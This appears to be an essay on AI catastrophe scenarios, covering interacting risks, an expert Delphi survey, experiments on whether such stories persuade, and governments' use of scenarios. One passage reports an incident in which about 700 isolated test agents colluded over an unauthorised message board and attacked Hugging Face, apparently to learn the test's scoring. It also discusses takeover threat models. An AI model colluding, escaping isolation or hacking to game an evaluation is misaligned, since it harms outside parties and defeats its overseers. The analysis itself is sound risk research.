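An energy ministry might correctly estimate a 10% chance of a blackout in a given year, and a central bank a 10% chance of a financial panic. The country could survive either one, but both together would be a catastrophe. The chance of that could be anywhere from zero to 10%, though a president who reads both reports may conclude that there is no risk because neither mentions a catastrophe. More careful work on either estimate would not narrow the range. The central bank's 10% could be correct as an average even if the chance of a panic were 50% in a year with a blackout and just under 6% in any other year. Narrowing the range requires information about how blackouts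 and panics are linked, which neither institution is responsible for studying.

AI can link separate systems without anybody intending it. If grid operators and banks come to rely on the same AI model, one flaw in the model could affect both. Automation also removes backups that used to stop a problem from spreading, such as staff who know how to run a system by hand.

But links can also reduce risk. In the first row of the table, the blackout frightens banks into preparing, which makes the catastrophe less likely than it would be by chance. Saying that "everything is connected" does not show that the total risk is higher. That requires knowing whether each connection raises or lowers the risk, and by how much. A list of 24 dangers has 276 pairs to assess, not counting groups of three or more.

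### What 272 experts rated

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is based on a list of exactly that length. Saeri and colleagues ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts rate anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

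Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimates were highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%).

One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risk, meaning harm from the interaction of AI systems, such as conflict, collusion or failures that cascade from one system to another. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe, or the five they most often named as a top concern. Even so, its average estimate, like that of every other category, stayed at 5% or more when the experts assumed cost-effective safety measures.

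The results for slow social harms fit the accumulative view better. With those safety measures in place, the concentration of power and the growth of inequality and unemployment each still had an 11% chance of causing catastrophe, compared with 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. Several experts explained that power and inequality are hard to fix by technical means because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it. However, unemployment could cost $100 billion without bringing society anywhere near collapse, so a "catastrophe" in this study can be much smaller than one in Kasirzadeh's sense.

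The estimates may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts were specialists without a tested record as forecasters, that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and that each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. They also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best general forecasters do.

The study also doesn't measure how the risks combine. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 85% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together. The researchers didn't ask about joint probabilities, and they warn readers not to infer a high overall risk from the separate figures, because the outcomes are probably correlated. They also had to label disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions separately, although they recognise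 that one affects the other. Readers can use the study as a good list of shocks, but not to judge whether interaction makes catastrophe more likely.

### A market crash and a break-in

Evidence about the links has to come from real events, such as the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Chin offers as a precedent for gradual loss of control. A single very large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all in less than half an hour. Traders had spent years automating the market, and the programs didn't need to be faulty or have hidden goals for it to fail within minutes. Prices recovered just as quickly, so the crash is evidence that cascades can be fast but don't always do lasting damage.

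Until recently there was little comparable evidence about modern AI agents, which can plan and act for long periods without supervision. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) said research on the subject was just beginning. They relied heavily on scenarios to find *emergent behaviour*, which is system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the system's parts. In one scenario, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid. They could, for example, herd, with many making the same move at once, or collude without explicit agreement. Darius and colleagues considered both sudden harms, such as a blackout, and slow ones, such as the political polarisation that social media can encourage.

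A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's investigation, published that August, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days, and OpenAI then found that its own agents were probably responsible.

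The incident lends some support to single-system stories. Such stories often require many copies of an AI to cooperate against their developers' wishes, and hundreds of agents did cooperate in an attack on a real company. They also pursued a test score by means that no one at OpenAI wanted. But METR's account doesn't describe a long-term plan or an attempt to gain power over people. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the copies act as one mind, and the victim found out quickly. A more capable group might have hidden better, but we can't tell from this incident whether it would have.

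The case also supports part of the interacting-technologies account. Safety staff who examined one agent at a time, and assumed that it could not contact the others, would have missed the behaviour that mattered, just as separate departments assessing blackouts and panics would miss how the two interact. But all the agents belonged to one company and were taking part in one evaluation. The attack did not spread from computing into finance or politics, and it provides no evidence about whether society is slowly losing its ability to recover. It shows that AI agents can form a system their developers didn't design, which is only an early step in Kasirzadeh's pathway.

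### Hard to date, test and tell

Readers can compare *AI 2027* with events as its dates pass, but they can rarely do this with accounts of how technologies interact. Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040 but says the time axis on her graph of the two hypotheses is purely illustrative. Nielsen gives no date for his disaster, and he expects AI to bring such large benefits at first that people who worry about it will mostly seem wrong.

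Their defenders can reasonably reply that an engineer may know a bridge is weakening without knowing when it will fall, but the engineer can measure the cracks. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers need to track how harms build up and find early signs that a threshold is near, but she leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. When critics say her model is too complex to be useful, she answers that the complexity makes it more realistic. Even a realistic model has to produce claims that people can check. She suggests computer simulations, which would at least require researchers to state how strong they think each link is, though the results will be unreliable if those estimates are poor.

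Nielsen compares the present debate to early arguments about climate change. At the start of the twentieth century, the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and agreement took another two or three decades. He thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the first stage. The later stages may also be harder to reach than they were for climate scientists, who could rely on well-understood physics and a long temperature record.

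These accounts are also awkward to write as stories. A slow decline has no central character and consists mostly of things that fail to happen, like a law that nobody passes. Kasirzadeh's scenario is mainly a list of worsening conditions until the attack on the power grids gives it a plot. Readers may therefore fear a single rogue AI too much compared with a slow decline, although a long list of separate dangers can also inflate an estimate.

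I expect sceptics to object most strongly that these accounts can treat any bad news, such as a bank failure, a bitter election or a rise in unemployment, as another step towards collapse. Nielsen's version can also accommodate good news, because he predicts a period of progress before the danger arrives. Single-system stories have a similar weakness, since their supporters can always say that a well-behaved AI is hiding its true goals.

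The remedy is to decide beforehand what would count against the theory. If power companies and hospitals recover faster after each new cyberattack, society is becoming more resilient, and the accumulative hypothesis should lose support. If wages keep their share of national income while AI does more of the work, the economic part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis should lose support too. Neither test would be conclusive, but a theory that passed several of them would deserve more belief than one that had never faced a test it could fail.

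### The two kinds compared

| | Single-system story | Interacting-technologies account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One misaligned AI, or copies of it acting together | Several technologies, AI systems and institutions that affect one another |
| Speed | Usually months or a few years once the AI has a large lead | Often years or decades of decline, then a quick collapse; a cheap new weapon could act much faster |
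| Warning signs | An AI deceives its testers, copies itself or gathers resources, unless it hides all this | Slower recovery from shocks, more concentrated power, governments that ignore the public; all of these also have other causes |
| Testability | Researchers can test for deception and hacking skill, but nobody can safely stage a takeover | Researchers can measure single links, but they have no agreed threshold for collapse |
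| Policies it favours | Alignment research, international monitoring of advanced AI, limits on development, emergency plans | Regulators in many sectors who share data, support for displaced workers, stronger defences outside AI companies |

Kasirzadeh would combine the policies in the last row, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of regulators watching everything else, but some of these policies conflict. Putting all advanced AI development into one guarded project makes it easier for a government to watch for a rogue system, but it also concentrates power, one of the harms the other account warns about. Spreading powerful AI widely prevents a monopoly and gives defenders better tools, but it also gives more people the means to make the cheap weapons Nielsen describes. The choice depends partly on which kind of catastrophe a government thinks is more likely.

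Many scenarios combine a gradual loss of human power with an AI takeover. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have lost most of their power before the AI kills them. In the second half of Christiano's 2019 essay, AI systems that seek influence exploit a world that already depends on them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI tries to seize power, and that it would succeed 5% of the time against a society that can still run its own power stations, armies and newsrooms. The chance of a takeover is then 0.5%. If a long decline has left people unable to run them, and the AI would succeed half the time, the chance is 5%, even though the AI is no more capable.

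## Do catastrophe stories change what people believe about AI?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read either a full-length AI scenario, such as *AI 2027* or the story of Sable, or something else. The experiments on imagined elections and arrests suggest that such a scenario could make a catastrophe seem more likely, but its effect on readers is unknown.

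Researchers have tested shorter material, including headlines, news articles, brief arguments, a public talk, and stories that take a few minutes to read. A headline only makes a claim, while an argument gives reasons for it and a story shows it happening to somebody. Some researchers asked people how worried they were, some asked for the probability of a disaster, and others asked which policies people wanted. A reader can become more worried without changing her estimate of the probability, or raise that estimate without wanting a new law.

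### Immersion and closeness

The usual explanation of how stories persuade is *narrative transportation*, or immersion in a story, which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described in 2000. An immersed reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and has little attention left for arguing with the text. A reader absorbed in whether OpenBrain's committee will vote to slow down is unlikely to ask why AI should make research 25 times faster.

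Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, generally find that stories shift beliefs and attitudes slightly on average. There is less evidence about how long the shift lasts, because most researchers question people as soon as they finish reading.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories that participants helped to write about their own lives. Each participant answered questions about herself, an AI system wrote an opening based on her answers, and she continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. Neither of the two experiments was about AI risk. The stories in the first, with 1,007 people, were about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to American science funding. Those in the second, with 894 people, were about a day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a story by an expert,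 and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table shows how much higher the personal-story group scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Topic | Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
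| Science funding | Support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attack | How close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack | Support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

With a difference of 0.54, the average person in the first group scores higher than about 70% of the second group. With a difference of 0.16, that share is about 56%. Both risks came to feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for the policy rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because many people already had firm opinions about science funding, while few had any about satellites. If they are right, AI stories will probably become less persuasive as people form opinions about AI.

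Immersion mattered less than people often assume. The researchers traced more than half of the change in policy attitudes to closeness and immersion together, but mostly to closeness, the feeling that the problem affects one's own life. They didn't assign people to feel close or immersed, so this analysis can't prove that either one caused the change. The comparison in the science experiment is also imperfect, because the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer, not a patient waiting for a doctor.

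The 14-month wait helped some participants picture the problem, while others rejected it as unrealistic. The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, and one participant found hers "a bit too doomsday to be believable." So a precise detail doesn't always make a story more convincing, even though added causes and motives raised people's estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

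### Worry rises, but not by much

The closest test of stories about AI harm was an honours project led by Tabi Ward. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about the project, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story. The topics included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics.

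People were more concerned after reading any of the stories, and the increase was larger when the story had an individual victim. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant but only 0.06 on the study's scale of concern. Ward's team attributes this difference to vividness, because readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. A chart caption in the post states the opposite, apparently by mistake. The post doesn't mention a control group that read something unrelated, so the randomised evidence covers only the difference between the versions.

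The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story in the set about an invented future event. An author can therefore show a catastrophe through one victim's experience before it has happened. *AI 2027* does little of this, since its main characters are companies, governments and AI systems.

The largest experiments used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, conducted between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductory texts about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York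 Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which could be chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a high rating without expecting the disaster to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added a separate question about likelihood within ten years, but they don't report in the main text of their article how the extinction headlines affected the answers on extinction.

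The experiments' main purpose was to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. In the second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than extinction. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

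This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract people from present harms. It is weaker evidence against the whole complaint, which is partly about money and government attention. A minister with one AI bill to write, or a foundation with one grant to give, may have to choose between the two kinds of risk even if voters can worry about both.

Longer texts can also change opinions in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people in the United States read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe AI risks. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the answers were if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't, was about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the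 second.

The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether people might lose control of AI, the subject closest to a takeover story. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing could be because the questions changed.

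Their main experiment, with another 718 people, compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", with versions that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference. It would be useful to know whether this also holds for scenarios, where an AI system may have a name, make plans and keep secrets.

### Changing the odds

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power. Each then read one of 11 short arguments and answered again. The first estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. After reading, 65% gave the same answer, 20% a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3%, which presumably means percentage points.

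One of the 11 arguments was a control. The pollsters presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Two of the real arguments did worse at raising people's estimates, and participants rated the music argument the third most compelling. At least some of the changes in estimates must therefore come from something other than the reasons people read, such as participants guessing what the pollsters wanted or forgetting an earlier answer.

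People who chose from a set of ranges gave much lower probabilities than those who used a slider or typed a number. In a first round with about 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. These were separate polls and may have differed in other ways, but the reversal suggests that reading a scenario with counterarguments could have the opposite effect from reading it alone.

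Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about AI systems as rivals to humanity. This doesn't support the worry that rogue AI is always the more persuasive danger. With only about 45 people per argument, though, the ranking could easily change in another poll. The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst. A commenter on the post suggested that the argument's example figure, a 5% chance of extinction, may have lowered the estimates of people who had started higher. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and didn't check it carefully for errors.

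A much larger shift in views followed a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where the audience heard an argument and a debate about it rather than a scenario. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

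Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

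| Earlier knowledge of the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. Newcomers changed their views the most, as they did in the science-funding experiment. They also gained the most confidence in their answers, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real learning. But a persuasive speaker can raise newcomers' confidence in an hour whether or not the speaker is right, and newcomers are less likely than experts to know the best counterarguments.

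The survey has serious weaknesses. It had no control group, the speaker co-authored it, and every respondent had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Although the survey was anonymous, some respondents may also have raised their answers because they knew the event's purpose.

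Experts seem harder to move. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings:

- a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- part of "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future of rapid AI progress
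- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as the baseline because it didn't mention extinction

Field's study is the nearest thing to a randomised test of a long AI scenario, because one of its readings was an excerpt from "Situational Awareness". Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but Field couldn't show that any of the readings had an effect. Experts found Russell's text the most convincing. Asked what was wrong with their reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending lines on a graph.

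Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that may escape control. This may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Of the 111 experts who started the survey, 87 got past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two texts can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the satellite stories' effect on policy attitudes. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and before reading, 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

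### Worry without new policies

An early date for an AI catastrophe may do little to change what people want from government, though such dates get a lot of attention and *AI 2027* has one in its title. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. These were short forecasts about jobs rather than stories about a disaster.

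UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading any of the forecasts increased concern about unemployment among 2,440 American adults. Reading them didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, and earlier dates were generally no more effective than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible. Readers in March 2024 had seen much less capable AI than exists now, so an early date might get a different response today.

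Campaigners have compared messages about extinction with other warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. The paper also argues that much of the public will find *AI 2027* unreal because people underestimate exponential growth, but the study didn't test how people react to the story.

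Their method ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have come last even if they all made people more willing to act than no message would have. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak slogan could lower a whole theme's result, as happened with mental health. The authors work on campaigns and policy about AI risk, and they already doubted before the test that talk of extinction mobilises people.

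A story may also fail to raise support for a policy because most people already support it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute leans toward advocacy, so its poll may overstate support, but if the true figure is close to that, even a very persuasive story could add only a few points. People can also support a rule without caring much about it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A scenario might matter more by moving AI up that list than by increasing support for a rule, but none of these experiments measured that.

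### What a proper test would look like

The strongest evidence is that people become slightly more concerned right after reading about AI harm. Probability estimates barely changed in the AI Impacts poll, and the larger rise at Harvard might have had several causes. No experiment has shown that a story about AI catastrophe increases support for a particular policy, although the satellite experiment shows that a story about another unfamiliar danger can. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and AI policy in their first two experiments, but their article focuses on the distraction hypothesis and doesn't report those results.

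A useful test of whether *AI 2027* changes readers' beliefs would compare four groups. One would read the scenario, another would read the same claims as a plain argument, a third would read the scenario with critics' replies, and the last would read an unrelated story of the same length. Detecting an effect as small as 0.16 standard deviations would require about 610 people in each group.

The researchers should ask participants for the probability of the exact story and, separately, of human extinction from AI by any route. Anyone who rates the story as more probable has broken the conjunction rule, and comparing the groups would show whether the narrative form makes that mistake more common. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later. Their analysis should include everyone assigned to the scenario, even those who stopped reading partway, because people who finish a long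 story about AI are likely to have been interested in the subject already.

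## What have governments and markets done with AI scenarios?

Most people in the experiments on headlines and short stories had no say over policy beyond a vote. A scenario that barely moves the public could still matter a great deal if the right official reads it, or if enough fund managers do. Journalists and campaigners often claim that this has happened, but "influence" can mean at least four things:

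1. An official read the scenario.
2. An official cited it, whether to praise it or to dismiss it.
3. The scenario put its subject on an agenda, so that people held a meeting or ordered a study they would otherwise have skipped.
4. Someone decided differently because of it.

Officials leave a clear record when they read or cite a scenario. To show that a scenario put something on an agenda, we need to know the order of events and what was on the agenda before. To show that it changed a decision, we also need to estimate what the official would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually look for other causes that could have produced the same decision.

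### A film and a novel

In the film *WarGames* (June 1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war because the machine can't distinguish a game from a real attack. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later, in a meeting about something else, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. About a week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

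The order of events fits, and we have a record of Reagan's question, which is better evidence than there is for most stories of this kind. But the government was already working on the problem. President Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency in 1981. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had been warning about break-ins since the late 1960s, and the film's writers had consulted him. The film therefore passed on a warning that specialists had already given, and it clearly put the subject on Reagan's agenda. It may have led him to sign his own directive sooner, but he signed it fifteen months after the film, and the agencies had their own reasons to want it.

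Reagan's directive also addressed only the half of the plot about intruders. It left out the question of how far to trust a machine with nuclear weapons, which is closer to today's AI scenarios.

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a terrorist attacks New York with an engineered virus, has a similar history. President Clinton read it and asked officials how realistic it was, as Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad recount in *Germs* (2001). In April 1998 he met a group of scientists to discuss biological weapons, and in May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians.

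The case that Preston's novel led Clinton to act is weaker than the case for *WarGames*, because other events had already given him reasons to act. A Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq admitted the same year that it had made biological weapons. Congress passed a law in 1996 to train American cities for such attacks, and in December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Clinton would very probably have done something about biological defence without reading the novel, but it seems to have made him more interested and perhaps quicker to act.

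In both cases the president read or watched the story by himself and asked his staff whether it was true, and they told him it was partly true. Without that answer from people he trusted, the story might have had no effect.

### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read an AI catastrophe scenario. In a May 2025 interview, he told the columnist Ross Douthat, who had earlier had Kokotajlo on his podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." AI was a small part of the conversation. The summary in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Vice President Vance* (2025) lists faith, immigration, the law and partisanship, but not AI.

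Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

People who want governments to take AI catastrophe seriously disagree about whether Vance's answer was good news. The optimists point out that a sitting vice president heard a question about pausing AI and didn't dismiss it. Officials in Washington have treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was unusual for one to admit any doubt. The pessimists reply that Douthat asked about losing control of AI, and Vance answered with a worry about losing to China. They think he took *AI 2027* as a reason to race, even though that same worry leads to everyone's death in the scenario's race ending.

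The story may have encouraged this. A rivalry between an American and a Chinese company drives most of the plot, and in the hopeful ending the American AI turns out to be aligned while the Chinese one doesn't. A hasty reader could conclude that safety and an American victory are the same thing, though Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope what they describe won't happen.

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, so he did not get the idea from the scenario. If anything, his answer to Douthat was slightly more open than that speech. By his own account, he read the scenario, and he cited it, but nobody has shown that it got a pause onto any White House agenda, and no decision of his is known to have changed because of it.

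### When the dates moved

A second White House reaction came after the AI 2027 authors moved their median forecasts later and Kokotajlo said so publicly. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled. This is Marcus's description, and he was making an argument of his own. A cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, he had panned the scenario when it appeared, calling it fiction rather than science and practically marketing material for companies that want investors to believe AGI is close.

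He also claimed that the United States had built its whole national policy on AI, and much of its economy, around a fantasy. As evidence, he says that the White House takes its cues from a few popular podcasts, that those podcasts welcomed *AI 2027* but wouldn't have him on to rebut it, and that many of the scenario's talking points turned up in Washington. He doesn't name a decision that would have been different without *AI 2027*.

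The order of events is also a problem. President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI in January 2025, before *AI 2027* was published, and companies were already spending heavily on data centres. The policy also aimed to speed up AI development, whereas an official who believed all of *AI 2027* would be looking for ways to slow it down. An official who believed only that AGI was coming in 2027 might well hurry. Marcus could be right that some officials did this, but similar talking points are poor evidence for it, because the same people were hearing about imminent AGI from the heads of the AI companies.

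Krishnan's reaction shows the risk of naming a year. A forecaster who puts her most likely year in a title will often see that year end without the event, even if her probabilities are accurate. Some officials will then feel cheated. She can explain the difference between a mode and a median, as Kokotajlo's team did, but fewer people will read the explanation than the title.

The loss of credibility also spreads to claims that don't depend on the date. The question of whether a company would notice that its AI was hiding its goals is the same in 2027 as in 2032. An official who decides that the whole scenario was a trick because the date moved will probably discard that question too, and may not look again when the dates shift back, as the authors' did a few months later. But without a specific year in its title, the scenario might never have reached the vice president.

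### Scenarios made for governments

Governments also commission scenarios or help write them. These get far less attention than *AI 2027*, but officials who could act on them are often involved in producing them.

On 26 March 2025, eight days before *AI 2027* came out, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted a day-long meeting in Ottawa on five futures for AI. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers built the futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

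| Scenario for 2030 | What AI is like | Response suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today's, but easier to control | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, mostly controllable, society vulnerable | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | International cooperation to avoid war |
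| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences nobody can control | International cooperation to stop anyone building one |

The organisers used these scenarios to widen what officials were prepared to consider. They asked participants to consider what they would do if each future happened, rather than which was most likely. The published recommendations are strong for a document that a government office was involved in. They include arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that not every participant necessarily agrees.

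Three of the five scenarios contain a superintelligence, and all three lead to international cooperation. This is partly because the organisers chose scenarios to highlight neglected risks. If they had picked five futures in which AI improves slowly, the same officials might have focused mainly on training programmes and hospital software. The exercise is still useful, but its recommendations are not independent evidence that superintelligence is the most important case.

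The workshop put the subject on an agenda for a day, but it is hard to tell whether it changed anything afterwards. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so an official who changed her mind could hardly be quoted on it. In their 2026 account, Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not attribute any Canadian decision to the workshop. They cite *AI 2027* in a footnote as one of several scenario studies, but the scenario came out too late to have shaped the workshop's discussion.

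Britain's Government Office for Science wrote its five scenarios for 2030 so that policymakers could test plans against them. The government published an earlier set by the same office in October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers had announced the summit in June, so the scenarios informed a meeting that was already planned. Officials used them to give people a shared set of possibilities to discuss.

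The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich democracies, has done similar work. A 2024 paper by its expert group on AI futures set out priorities among possible benefits, risks and policies, and a 2026 paper describes four courses that AI progress could take by 2030, from a stall to an acceleration. The OECD can't regulate anybody, so it can affect policy only through its member governments. Its work has also visibly influenced other people's scenarios. Cass-Beggs used to run the OECD's strategic foresight, and he and da Mota refer readers to its work for examples and method.

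None of these exercises is documented as having led to a decision. That is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because civil servants rarely announce that a workshop changed a draft. The public can see the posts and interviews when a story spreads on social media, but not a paragraph being cut from a cabinet paper.

### *Europe 2031*

In mid-June 2026 eight European researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031*, a story of nearly 20,000 words about Europe falling behind in AI. One of them, Daan Juijn, had earlier worked on the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios. *Europe 2031* instead tells one story with one bad ending and makes a clear set of recommendations.

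*Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) summarises the plot of the scenario, in which a European Commission official tries to make her superiors take AI seriously while a fellow European gets rich in Silicon Valley. Europe's shortfall in data-centre capacity against the United States grows from about 16 gigawatts to more than 200. In 2031 three European leaders hand over control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for advanced chips, after the American vice president tells them they will otherwise lose access to American computing power.

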